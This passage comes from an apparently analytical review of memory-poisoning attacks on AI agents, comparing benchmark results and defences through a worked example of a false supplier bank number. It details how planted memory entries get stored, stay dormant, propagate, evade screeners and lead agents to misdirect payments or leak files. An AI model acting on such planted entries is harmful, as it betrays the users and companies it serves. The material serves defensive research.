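| Attack | Signal | OpenClaw: write rate | Later effect | End-to-end | HERMES: write rate | Later effect | End-to-end |
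|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Strong | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | Strong | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Repetition before compaction | Strong | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| False fact, no instruction | Weak | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
| False record of a past success | Weak | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
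| Hostile step in a new skill | Weak | not tested | not tested | not tested | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |

The average write rate, with each class weighted equally, was 34.25% on OpenClaw and 66.67% on HERMES. The HERMES average includes the skill attacks. Without them it would be slightly higher, at 68.3%, so they don't account for the gap.

Dash and colleagues conclude that strong signals worked better than weak ones on OpenClaw (about 44% against 20% on average) and that the two were nearly level on HERMES (68% against 65%). But some individual classes don't fit this pattern. OpenClaw stored false records of past successes more often than explicit commands, and on HERMES the explicit command had the lowest write rate of all six classes. One possible reason is that developers have trained models to distrust blatant commands in outside text. Models may be less suspicious of a made-up account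 of how somebody solved the problem last month.

### Why HERMES stored more and acted on more

Both agents ran the same model, so the gap must come from the software and prompts around it. The false facts give the cleanest comparison because they contain no request to save anything, so whether they are stored depends on the agent's policy and how the model interprets it. OpenClaw stored 8.33% of them and HERMES stored 64.50%. Dash and colleagues attribute this to HERMES's more permissive policy, which seems the best explanation.

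They also point to a compaction threshold of 2,200 characters in HERMES, which hostile text can easily reach. Nous Research now describes that number as the maximum size of the file that holds the agent's notes. When a new entry won't fit, the write fails instead of triggering compaction, and the agent has to shorten or delete older entries before trying again. If HERMES worked the same way during the experiment, the small limit would have made the agent rewrite its notes often, which is a different process from summarising a long conversation. The 85.17% for repetition may therefore be less informative about compaction than its label implies.

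The later effects differ even more than the write rates, averaging 17.40% on OpenClaw and 64.70% on HERMES. HERMES copies its notes into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a hostile entry reaches the model whether or not it is relevant to the question, and the retrieval rate for such notes is essentially 1.

Dash and colleagues seem to oversimplify when they say that OpenClaw, by contrast, reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. A version of OpenClaw's *Memory overview* from May 2026, shortly before the study appeared, describes a long-term memory file that loads at the start of every direct-message session, along with the notes from that day and the day before. Only older notes would have needed a search. The hostile entries may have ended up in files that the follow-up sessions didn't load, or the agent may have seen them and not acted on them. MPBench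 can't distinguish these possibilities, because it measured retrieval and use together.

Both products have also changed since Dash and colleagues tested them, so the percentages shouldn't serve as a current safety ranking. Nous Research describes a scan that blocks new entries with known injection patterns, and OpenClaw now keeps items from untrusted sources out of its long-term file.

### Why the write rate can mislead

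Conditional commands had fairly similar write rates on the two agents, 67.89% and 76.00%. Someone who stopped there would call both agents badly exposed and leave it at that. Multiplying by the later effect gives a different picture:

$$\text{OpenClaw: } 0.6789\times0.1379\approx0.09\qquad \text{HERMES: } 0.7600\times0.9276\approx0.70$$

The attack succeeded from start to finish about 9% of the time on OpenClaw and 70% on HERMES. These figures are the rate at which agents stored the hostile entries multiplied by the rate at which stored entries later took effect. The two rates can be multiplied because Dash and colleagues measured the later effect on the same entries that the agents had stored.

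Even within a single agent, write rates can be a poor guide to end-to-end rates. OpenClaw stored conditional commands almost four times as often as explicit ones, but the end-to-end rates were nearly equal, at 9.4% for conditional commands and 8.1% for explicit ones, because explicit commands had much more effect once in memory.

That near-tie holds for one later session. If ten later sessions were independent, the formula for repeated chances would give about 52% for the conditional command and 18% for the explicit one. The write rate is therefore a poor guide to what happens in the next session, but a better guide to what could happen over many sessions.

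### How far the numbers travel

MPBench used only one model, but Zhan and colleagues found that the average rate of lost attribution differed almost sixfold between models given the same histories. The memory software also matters. In the MemoryDojo runs, Mem0 stored some part of the attack 61% of the time, while the four other systems did so at least 97% of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that Mem0 discards some of the hostile text, along with other content, when it extracts short facts. The MemoryDojo count includes fragments of an instruction, so it treats attacks as successful more readily than MPBench's does.

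Dash and colleagues delivered the hostile text in a partly artificial way. For email, web browsing and the workplace chat service Slack, they put the outside material next to the user's request, labelled it as external data and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. A deployed agent would normally fetch the material with a tool and might get no such warning, so the warning could have made the write rates too low. But the test agent always received the hostile passage, while a deployed agent might never open the email, which could have made the rates too high. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

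Other choices favoured the attacker. The follow-up question always concerned the subject of the hostile entry, so the later effect is higher than it would be for an ordinary question. The conditional attacks also worked only if the user gave the expected reply, which not every user will do.

The study leaves out attackers who are users of a shared memory store. It also tests whether existing detectors would have caught the attacks it covers, which is relevant to checking content as it is written to memory.

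An attacker could also improve on the templates. Yang and colleagues had a language model revise hostile text over several rounds, using feedback from trial runs against each memory system. The write rate on Mem0, the system that had stored the fewest attacks, rose from 61% to 77%.

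## How a stored entry changes what the agent does later

Suppose Alder's agent reads another fraudulent email, which claims that Norwell has changed banks, and saves "Norwell's account now ends 4417". The true entry, with the account ending in 2290, is still in the store. When a colleague asks which account to pay, the retrieval step may put either entry, or both, in the prompt.

### Outranking the true entry

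The colleague's question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), as before. If the false entry happens to have the same embedding, the scores are:

- "Norwell's account now ends 4417": 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.00
- "Norwell's account ends 2290": still 0.96

With *k* = 1, the agent retrieves only the false number. With *k* = 2, it retrieves both, but the word "now" makes the false entry look like an update to the true one. Because the false entry's score of 1.00 is the highest possible, Alder can't make the true entry outrank it by rewording the true entry.

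An exact match between a stored entry and a query is unlikely when embeddings have a thousand numbers, but the attacker's entry only has to be closer to the query than the legitimate entries are. People ask predictable questions about suppliers' accounts, so an attacker can word a false claim to resemble those questions without seeing the store.

An attacker can also fill the retrieved results with several false entries. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, planted false records of past successes in the memory of DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the open-source project MetaGPT, running on GPT-4o. The agent saves each completed task with the steps it took, and uses records of similar tasks as examples for new ones. The planted records described ordinary data work with one unsafe step, such as skipping a validation check or uploading files to an outside server, and had labels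 like "validated". A small number of these records made up a large share of what the agent retrieved for harmless requests.

DataInterpreter ran one search for shared words and another for similar embeddings, and gave the model the best *k* records from each. This made the attack easier, because a false record had to rank well in only one search to reach the model.

The setup made the attack easier because the agent ran code from a README file, and that code built the memory store with exactly the false records the attacker had chosen. As with MemoryTrap, an attacker who can get code to run has other options. The result is still some evidence about retrieval, but only for records in the attacker's own wording.

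### Dormancy

A stored entry has no effect until it reaches the model. Between payments to Norwell, the false number stays in the store, but the agent's behaviour looks normal as it sorts receipts and books meetings. This dormancy helps the attacker because anyone who tests the agent just after it reads the email will find nothing wrong, and by the time the money goes missing, people may have forgotten the email.

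Some attacks are designed to stay dormant at first. *DriftGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in behaviour, lists earlier attacks that plant memories to take effect only when a sensitive topic comes up. It also lists an attack that splits harmful content into fragments that look harmless separately but do damage when the agent retrieves them together.

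How long an entry stays dormant depends on how the software gives memories to the model. Some software loads everything it has saved into every prompt. The false number is then in the prompt from the next session onwards, even if the user is asking about holidays, and the attack depends only on whether the model acts on it. Other software searches its memories on demand, so the entry stays dormant until the user asks a question that resembles it. Most questions don't, but the question the attacker cares about, how to pay Norwell, does.

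*Hidden in Memory* compared these designs using two kinds of hostile entry. Preference entries gave the assistant a false belief about the user, such as a favourite brand, a political view or a health condition. Action entries concerned how an agent should use its tools, such as where to upload exported files. The table shows how often each design passed a hostile entry to the model, as a range across the six models tested.

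| How memories reach the model | Preference entry, related request | Preference entry, unrelated request | Action entry, related request | Action entry, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second model picks the relevant ones | 90–95% | 3–8% | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Vector search, best 5 | 90–92% | 3–6% | 100% | 98–99% |
| Vector search, best 15 | 97–99% | 34–44% | 100% | 99% |
| Everything loaded | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

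With vector search, action entries were hardly ever dormant, because the search returned them for almost every request, related or not, even when it returned only five entries from a pool of 40 to 60. The researchers' explanation is that requests to an agent and instructions about an agent's work are close in meaning whatever their subject. The rest of the pool may also have mattered. If few of the other entries concerned agent work, few would have matched the requests as closely as the hostile one did. A store full of Alder's bookkeeping notes would contain more close matches.

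### When the model takes stored text for an instruction

A memory's effect also depends on where the software puts it in the prompt. Spring's *CVE-2026-41713* (May 2026) describes a high-severity flaw in Spring AI, an open-source library for adding language models to Java programs. A malicious user could write a message that the program would save and the model would later interpret in a way the developer hadn't intended.

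The flaw was in a component called PromptChatMemoryAdvisor, which copied the saved conversation into the system prompt. An earlier version of Spring's *Chat Memory* documentation describes the component as adding the history "as plain text". A sentence typed by a user could therefore end up in the same block of text as the developer's rules, and if it imitated their style, the model might treat it as one of them. MITRE's *Prompt Injection via Memory Poisoning in PromptChatMemoryAdvisor* (2026) classes this as a failure to neutralise special elements in a template, meaning that inserted text could pass for part of the template.

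According to the current version of Spring's *Chat Memory*, the component now labels each message with its speaker and replaces any characters that could forge a label. Spring has still deprecated it, and Gopinathan (2026), in *Spring AI 1.0.7, 1.1.6, 2.0.0-M6 Available Now*, reports that it was removed in 2.0.0-M6. The recommended replacement keeps old messages out of the system prompt and passes each one to the model separately, marked as coming from the user or the assistant.

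Spring AI also has a component that searches a vector store and adds the results to the system prompt. It labels the entries too, and tells the model to treat them as history, not instructions. Spring says this "reduces, but does not eliminate" the risk, and advises developers whose agents have tools to use the separate messages instead.

This is a borderline case of memory poisoning as defined here, because by default Spring AI keeps only the last 20 messages of a conversation, in the running program, and a hostile message would soon drop out. If developers save conversations to a database, the message could last much longer. Separating the speakers does not prevent harm from a plain false statement such as "Norwell's account now ends 4417".

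### How often a sleeping entry succeeds

*Hidden in Memory* followed hostile entries through all three stages. The researchers paired each of 700 documents, including news articles, legal filings and code, with a false memory that an attacker might want to plant. Of these memories, 500 were preference entries and 200 were action entries. Each document contained a hidden request to save its false memory, and the user asked the assistant an ordinary question about the document.

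For the later stages, the researchers took 200 entries of each kind and started a new conversation without the document. Half of the new requests concerned the same subject as the false memory. The researchers tested preference entries in a conversation of three to six turns and action entries in a simulated workplace built with OpenClaw.

The table shows the write rates when the assistant decided what to save, and the end-to-end rates for related requests when a second model picked the relevant memories.

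| Model | Write rate, preferences | Write rate, actions | End-to-end, preferences | End-to-end, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 41.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 58.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 52.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 73.9% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 69.0% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | not reported | not reported |

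The end-to-end figures come from one fixed version of the attack, which in some cases was somewhat less successful at getting entries stored. For example, it got GPT-5.4 to store about 80% of action entries rather than 97%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to store action entries far more often than the other models, and it often told the user that the document contained a suspicious request. When the other models didn't obey the request, they mostly ignored it without comment. But Claude's advantage was almost entirely in what it refused to store. When the researchers put action entries into its memory themselves, Claude acted on 60% of them in related tasks. With preference entries, it even had a higher end-to-end rate than GPT-5.4, which stored nearly everything, though less than half of it affected its answers.

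The results tables show that retrieved entries caused the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of evaluations on related agent tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowest and Gemini 3.1 Pro highest. On unrelated tasks, the rate was 6–17%. The abstract gives the 60–89% range without saying that it covers only related tasks. The introduction wrongly gives the same range as the rate at which agents retrieved the entries, which was 94–98% for related tasks.

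The researchers think relevance matters so much because a hostile entry works best when it looks like useful background. An agent with a stored entry saying that its user always wants exports sent to a certain address can send them there and still do everything the user asked. Following the entry doesn't conflict with the user's request, so the agent has no obvious reason to stop.

This may also explain why entries designed to leak private data were among the hardest to get into memory but had the highest use rate of any category once there, from 44% for Claude to 67% for Gemini across related and unrelated tasks combined. An instruction to send files elsewhere looks suspicious when a document asks the agent to save it, but looks like a normal part of the task when it appears in a list of the user's preferences.

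### Unrelated requests

End-to-end rates for unrelated agent tasks were low, at 0–5% when a second model chose the memories and 0–11% when the software loaded all of them. Loading everything does more harm in these tasks because it adds the entry to prompts that should not contain it. It made little difference for related tasks, because the agents were already retrieving nearly all of those entries.

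The study also estimates a much higher figure, 27.5%, for Gemini with vector search and unrelated agent tasks, but this is probably too high. The researchers measured how often vector search returned the entry but not how often Gemini then acted on it, so they used the rate from the experiment with the second model. That rate was 41.7%, or five out of twelve entries, all of which a model had already picked out as relevant. With everything loaded, Gemini acted on 10.6% of the entries in unrelated tasks. Vector search also returned all of these entries, so the true figure should be near the 7% that the researchers found for full loading.

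### A separate program that writes the memories

The researchers repeated the writing stage with a separate model managing memory. This model received the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so the false claim had to appear in the reply before it could be stored. This lowered the write rates in every comparison. GPT-5.5, for example, fell from 99.8% to 75.0% for preferences and from 91.5% to 46.5% for actions.

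How often the false memory was stored depended heavily on which model wrote to memory. Given the same conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 stored it 24% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 64% of the time. The main experiment used Flash-Lite, the most permissive of the five models compared, so a more cautious model would have produced lower rates.

The researchers also tried some of the attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The researchers had picked attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, which helps explain why Claude's rate was so far above its 6.5% write rate for actions. The test shows that successful attacks carry over to the real products, but it doesn't measure how often Claude stores what attackers send it.

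### Five memory systems compared

*Hidden in Memory* varied the model and mostly tested one later session, while MemoryDojo varies the memory system and runs the agent through many sessions. Yang and colleagues built 155 sequences of tasks, with each task in a new session. In 93 of them, all the tasks come from one area (office tasks, travel, banking or workplace chat). Another 31 mix all four areas, and the last 31 place about 48 sessions of harmless conversation before the mixed tasks.

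The attacker plants text only once in each sequence. In banking, the attacker's goal is to make the agent transfer $10 to a certain account, and in travel, it is to make the agent recommend a certain hotel.

The table gives the results for the 93 single-domain sequences with GPT-5.6 Luna. The last column gives the results for hostile text that a model had revised for each memory system.

| System | Later sessions that retrieved hostile text | Use rate | Later sessions affected | Sequences affected at least once | Later sessions affected, revised text |
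|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 23% | 21% | 46% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 23% | 8% | 25% | 9% |
| Letta | 65% | 24% | 15% | 17% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 14% | 8% | 15% | 21% |
| Memora | 86% | 24% | 20% | 39% | 30% |

Graphiti and Mem0 had equally few affected sessions, but for different reasons. Mem0 stored some of the attack in only 61% of sequences. The retrieval column counts every later session, including those in sequences where nothing hostile was stored, so Mem0's figure of 57% means that it retrieved what it had stored most of the time, perhaps in nine sessions out of ten. Its protection came from storing none of the attack in the other sequences. Graphiti stored the attack almost every time, but its search returns only extracted facts, which often didn't include the attack. In one banking sequence that Yang and colleagues examined, Graphiti kept the hostile text word for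 word but never returned it to the agent.

The Memora system links short facts to the full sessions they came from. A search can return a harmless fact, follow its link, and add the whole original session to the prompt, including any hostile text in it. That text doesn't have to resemble the question to reach the prompt.

MemoryDojo's use rates are much lower than the 60–89% in *Hidden in Memory*. The higher figure covers requests on the same subject as the hostile entry, whereas MemoryDojo's agents went on to whatever task came next. MemoryDojo also counts a retrieval when the agent sees only a fragment of the attack, which may not be enough to act on. The typical rate for a working agent probably lies between the two, depending on how much of its work involves the attacker's subject.

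Revising the text mostly changed what the agent did after retrieval. On Letta, the use rate rose from 24% to 64%, while retrieval rose by only seven percentage points. The revision also changed when the attack took effect on all five systems. The agent was more likely to misbehave in the session where it read the original text than in a later one, but the revised text reversed this. On Mem0, with the revised text, the agent carried out the attack immediately in 10% of sequences and in 21% of later sessions. A company that watches an agent only straight after it reads something from outside would miss much of this misbehaviour.

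The results also depend on the model. Yang and colleagues tried the same revised text on three other models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved hostile text in every later session, and the agent acted on it in 15% of them. With GPT-5.4 mini, Graphiti retrieved it in 38% of sessions, and the agent acted on it in 0.3%.

### Attacks cluster

The formula for repeated chances assumed that sessions were independent, but MemoryDojo shows that they can be far from independent. On Letta, the original attack affected 15% of later sessions. If those sessions had been independent, about 65% of sequences would have had at least one success, given their lengths, but only 17% did. On A-MEM, the expected figure under independence would be about 75%, but the actual figure was 46%.

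On Letta, all of the affected sessions must come from the 17% of sequences where the attack succeeded, so it probably worked in most of the sessions in those sequences. Letta's design would produce this all-or-nothing pattern, because the agent sees hostile text in its core notes every time but sees hostile text in the archive only if a search retrieves it.

For a company with many customers, an average can hide the damage. An attack that affects 15% of sessions could be a small nuisance for every customer, or it could leave one customer in six with an agent that serves the attacker in nearly every session.

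### Persistence and propagation

A hostile entry can persist or propagate. It persists when it stays in the store and the agent retrieves it again. It propagates when its content gets into new entries, or into older, harmless entries that the system rewrites.

At Alder, the false account number could spread through an accurate record. The agent would retrieve the number, pay the account ending in 4417, and save "Paid Norwell's March invoice to the account ending 4417". The new entry supports the false one, and it came from the agent's own work rather than a stranger's email. If it scores above 0.96 the next time somebody asks about Norwell, a top-2 search will return two entries that give 4417 and omit the real account. Deleting the first entry would no longer be enough, and removing everything derived from it requires a record of where each entry came from.

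Yang and colleagues measured both processes by comparing the store before and after the attack session. They treated any entry that gained hostile content in that session as an original, and hostile entries from later sessions as propagation. Whenever an agent retrieved hostile text, they checked which type it was.

With the original attack text, most of these retrievals (60–82%, depending on the memory system) involved only original entries. Another 1–8% involved only propagated entries, and 13–32% involved both. With the revised text, propagated entries were present in 37–63% of retrievals, up from 18–40%. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries that agree with each other can make an instruction look like an established requirement. That seems likely, but the causation could also run the other way, since an agent that obeys an instruction more often also creates more records of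 doing so.

These figures may understate propagation in some products. MemoryDojo leaves retrieved memories out of the record that the system uses to write new ones, so a hostile entry can spread only through what the agent does or says. A product that summarises the whole context, old memories included, could copy the entry directly.

If DataInterpreter copies an unsafe step from a planted record and the task still succeeds, it saves that step again as its own experience. This lets the step spread through its memory, much like the self-reinforcing skills that Dash and colleagues describe.

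### Age and clutter

Hostile entries tend to lose influence as a store fills up. In MemoryDojo's mixed sequences of up to 60 sessions, the share of sessions affected by an attack fell with distance from it on four of the five systems. On the fifth, Letta, the share stayed at about 15% throughout, probably because Letta's core notes don't compete with newer entries.

Existing memories had a larger effect. In the sequences that began with some 48 sessions of harmless conversation, hostile text reached the agent less often on every system:

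| System | Later sessions affected | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 4.7% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 1.5% | 13% |
| Letta | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 2.6% | 22% |
| Memora | 5.3% | 45% |

The attack worked most consistently on Letta in new accounts, but it had no later successes in accounts that already held notes. Yang and colleagues think the existing notes influenced what Letta promoted to its core memory, so the hostile text usually didn't get there. If that's right, the feature that makes Letta's core dangerous in a new account also protects it in an older one, and attackers are most likely to succeed early.

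Experiments that begin with an empty memory therefore probably overstate the risk to somebody who has used an agent for a year, but the risk is still worrying. Although Memora's agents acted on the attack in only about one later session in twenty, nearly half of the sequences included at least one success, and a single success can be enough to steal a payment.

### Slow drift

Unlike the attacks described so far, a gradual attack may have no moment when the agent does something visibly wrong. Suppose Alder's agent learns from one email that Norwell's invoices are usually routine, from another that routine invoices don't need a second approval, and from a third that Norwell's prices are going up. None of these would trouble a reviewer, but together they could lead the agent to pay a large false invoice without asking anyone.

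Researchers at the University of Calgary studied memory poisoning in 2,614 simulated sequences of agent steps, and one of them describes the work in *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* (Homeland Security News Wire). They compared four types of attack, which they call chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Backdoor attacks, which wait for a trigger, and slow-drift attacks could both get past evaluations that checked one step at a time, and became apparent only in later interactions.

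The article gives no success rates and its sequences were simulated, so we can't tell from it how often slow drift would work against a real product. Its point is that an evaluator who checks each step separately can find every one acceptable and still end up with a compromised agent. Comparing the agent's behaviour over many sessions would have a better chance of catching the change, but the evaluator would then have to distinguish an attack from the agent's intended use of memory to learn its user's habits.

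### When the agent can look up the answer

An agent that can consult an authoritative source often retrieves a false memory and still answers correctly. In tests with a simulated finance assistant, the memory search returned a false figure, such as the wrong rent, almost every time, but the assistant adopted it in fewer than one answer in ten. A study that reports only how often an agent retrieves hostile entries could therefore make an attack look ten times as effective as it is.

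It is less clear how much the tool helped. The assistant resisted most of the false figures even without ledger data, and partial access to the account ledger improved its results by only a few percentage points. It could also draw on the user's profile and the true memories. False amounts for pay and rent succeeded fairly often, while some other false facts never did.

A lookup also works only if the fact is recorded somewhere. A company's ledger shows the rent, but no database records whether a user really wants exported files sent to a certain address or prefers one brand of software. Many of the entries in *Hidden in Memory* were of this kind, which may partly explain why its use rates were so much higher.

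Alder could keep a register of suppliers' account numbers and have the agent check it before every payment. That check alone wouldn't expose the false entry about Norwell, because the entry records a change of account. If the agent finds 2290 in the register and 4417 in its memory, the register might just be out of date. To resist the attack, the agent would need a firm rule to use the register's number over the one in memory, or a person at Alder would have to phone Norwell on a number that didn't come from the email.

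## Checking a memory by its content before it is stored

Alder's register of account numbers helps only at payment, when the false entry about Norwell is already in memory. The agent's software could instead examine the entry before saving it, which is called write-time validation. The simplest form is a content check, which evaluates an entry by its text. Dash and colleagues found that agents typically have no step between deciding to remember something and storing it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, calls validation "the missing gate" and notes that most work on it filters memories at retrieval instead.

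### Four kinds of content check

A format rule requires an entry to have a certain structure. *Membrane* (2026), a design for a memory that stores profiles of attacks, uses ordinary program code to compare each new record with a fixed template and reject any that doesn't fit. Alder could require every bank entry to contain a supplier's name and a number of the right length. Such rules are predictable and need little computation, but a false number of the right length would pass.

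Pattern matching searches for suspicious wording, such as "remember that" or "from now on". It catches careless attackers, but anyone who rewords the request gets past it.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to score text as hostile or harmless. For example, Meta's PromptGuard, a small classifier for prompt injection, can detect commands in wordings that nobody listed in advance.

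The most flexible check is a second language model acting as a judge. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests a judge that reads the proposed entry, a label for its source and a summary of existing memory, then returns a risk score, a decision and a short reason. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) is instead designed to stop a model from storing its own inventions. It queries the model about a proposed fact several times and stores the fact only if the average support is high enough. A lie in an email would probably pass this test if the email were still in the model's context, because every answer would rely on it.

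A poisoned memory entry such as "Norwell's account now ends 4417" has the right format and contains no command, so a classifier trained on injected commands would have little basis for flagging it. An LLM judge has the best chance of catching it, since it might detect that the entry changes where money goes.

### Screening the input or checking the entry

A content check can run on an email before the agent reads it (an input screener) or on the sentence the agent proposes to save (an entry check).

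An input screener and a check on the memory entry can have quite different evidence. When the stationery shop hides a request to AI assistants in its email footer, the input screener can examine the whole request. The extracting model may then drop the request and write only "Alder prefers this shop", which looks the same as an honest entry.

An entry check also has far less text to read, can evaluate that text as something about to be stored, and can compare it with existing memories. It also covers compaction, where a model may combine several innocent-looking passages into one harmful claim. An input screener would have to predict that claim from the passages.

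Dash and colleagues tested four input screeners built to detect prompt injection. The table shows how many hostile texts each one caught and how many harmless texts it wrongly flagged, before and after the researchers retrained or adapted three of them for memory poisoning.

| Screener | Hostile texts caught | False alarms | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
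| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model, was clearly the best, but it missed about one in six strong-signal attacks and more than half of the weak-signal ones. DataFilter flagged harmless texts more often than hostile ones.

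Retraining helped little overall, and PromptArmor got slightly worse. PIGuard was a partial exception. After retraining, it detected 47% of weak-signal attacks, up from 18%, but it detected slightly fewer strong-signal attacks and raised 16 times as many false alarms. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural and that better training data won't remove it.

They also report that PromptArmor flagged 42.5% of weak-signal attacks and 1% of harmless texts, which contradicts their description of these attacks as indistinguishable from legitimate content. If PromptArmor couldn't tell the two apart, it would have flagged both equally often. Many of the attacks must have differed from the harmless examples in some way, perhaps only in subject.

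Dash and colleagues conclude that defences should act when an agent writes to memory. That may be right, but their experiment doesn't show it, because they ran all four screeners on the input and none on a proposed memory entry.

### When hostile texts are rare

A false alarm rate of 1% sounds negligible. Whether it is depends on how many of the texts are hostile to begin with, which is called the base rate. Suppose a company's agents read 100,000 texts, of which 100 are hostile, and PromptArmor screens them all:

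| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 68 | 32 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

There are 1,067 alarms, and only 68 of them are real. With *b* for the base rate, the share of real alarms is

$$P(\text{hostile}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.6767\,b}{0.6767\,b+0.01\,(1-b)}$$

If one text in 1,000 is hostile (*b* = 0.001), only about 6% of alarms are real. In a test with equal numbers of hostile and harmless texts, over 98% of the same detector's alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, about one text in 70 would have to be hostile.

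The 6% is a rough estimate. PromptArmor's results seem to come from a sample of 300 hostile and 300 harmless texts, because the percentages match whole numbers of cases at that size but not at the size of the full benchmark. The 1% false alarm rate would then be based on three false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. In the example, the share of alarms that are real could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 25%.

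Whether it is acceptable for only 6% of alarms to be real depends on what happens after an alarm. If the software silently discards everything flagged, the agent loses 1% of what it could have learned from harmless texts, which most users would never notice. If a person investigates each alarm at a cost of $20, each hostile text caught costs about $315. That is worth paying to catch a false change of bank details, but not a false claim about a user's favourite stationery shop.

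A second detector could recheck the 1,067 alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and made independent mistakes, it would confirm about 46 hostile texts and 10 harmless ones, so 82% of the remaining alarms would be real. But more than half of the attacks would then get through, and two detectors that read the same words are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

### Tests on the entry itself

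Checks on the entry seem to do much better, although the best evidence for this leaves out some of their drawbacks. Gao and colleagues tested ten language models on 1,227 cases. Each case had a proposed entry or set of entries that served an attacker, and a later question that gave it a chance to take effect. The test stored every proposed entry unless a check blocked it.

The cases are of three types: a single entry that is harmful on its own, several entries that do harm only in combination, and an entry that has no effect until a certain situation arises. The table shows the share of cases in which the later answer matched the attacker's aim.

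| Check | All cases | Single entry | Joint entries | Triggered entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Contradiction with trusted memories | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Second model as judge | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| PromptGuard classifier | 27.7% | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% |
| Novelty compared with trusted memories | 43.4% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Perplexity | 58.6% | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% |
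| Contradiction, novelty and source weighting combined | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

Filtering by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, was a poor way to catch poisoned memories. Genuine technical notes full of addresses and settings look more surprising than a well-written lie. The filter discarded so much useful memory that accuracy without any attack fell from 94% to 61%.

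The other checks left that accuracy almost unchanged, at around 93% or 94%, but this is weak evidence of how often they reject honest news. The researchers loaded the honest background memories straight into the store without running the contradiction and novelty checks on them. Where a check had an adjustable threshold, they tuned it on separate data to keep about 85% of honest memories. If a check rejected the other 15% in normal use, the company with 100,000 items would lose about 15,000 honest ones. Even if the check caught all 100 hostile items, fewer than one in 150 of the rejected items would be hostile.

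Gao and colleagues also tried a control that rejected every new entry. The attacker's success rate fell to 3.7%, but the agents were correct only 2.2% of the time on questions that depended on a legitimate update.

Two other results are less encouraging. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier benchmark in which detectors based on advanced language models missed 66% of poisoned entries. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that sanitised content against the MPBench attacks. Across four agent models, the sanitiser lowered the end-to-end rate by 0.4 to 8.3 percentage points, from starting rates of 11% to 50%. These results may differ from those for Gao's judge because of the cases, instructions or thresholds used, so a developer can't assume that having a second model check memories will provide any particular level of protection.

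### Entries that do harm together or later

Gao and colleagues illustrate joint harm with three remarks from separate conversations: that a company has two systems for releasing software, that the new one is faster, and that the new one is at a certain address. Each remark seems harmless on its own, but an agent that retrieves all three may send the next release to that address, which belongs to the attacker.

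The checks in the experiment processed the pieces in order and could compare each one with what was already stored, but they did not reliably stop the attack. Having the check consider every combination would not be an easy fix. In a store of 1,000 entries, a new entry forms 499,500 groups of three with the existing ones, and whether any group is harmful may depend on a question that nobody has asked yet.

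A joint attack works only if the agent retrieves all its pieces at once. In the tests, the agent retrieved three entries per question. Under write-time checks, 39% of the joint attacks got all their pieces into memory but not all into the prompt. Retrieving more entries per question makes it more likely that all the pieces reach the prompt. When they did, they contributed to the attacker's result in about 84% of cases.

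A triggered entry is a standing instruction with a condition, such as copying a certain report to an outside address at the end of each month. Gao and colleagues argue that write-time checks have a structural blind spot for both joint and triggered entries, because the harm appears only later. The table supports this better for joint entries, where the judge reduced successful attacks by 57%, compared with 73% for single entries and 75% for triggered ones. A condition delays the harm, but the condition and the outside address are both in the text, so a careful reader can object to them when the entry is written.

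Another 2026 paper, also called *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues), presents an attack whose planted entries get past common filters, including those based on perplexity and paraphrasing.

### When honest and hostile entries have the same text

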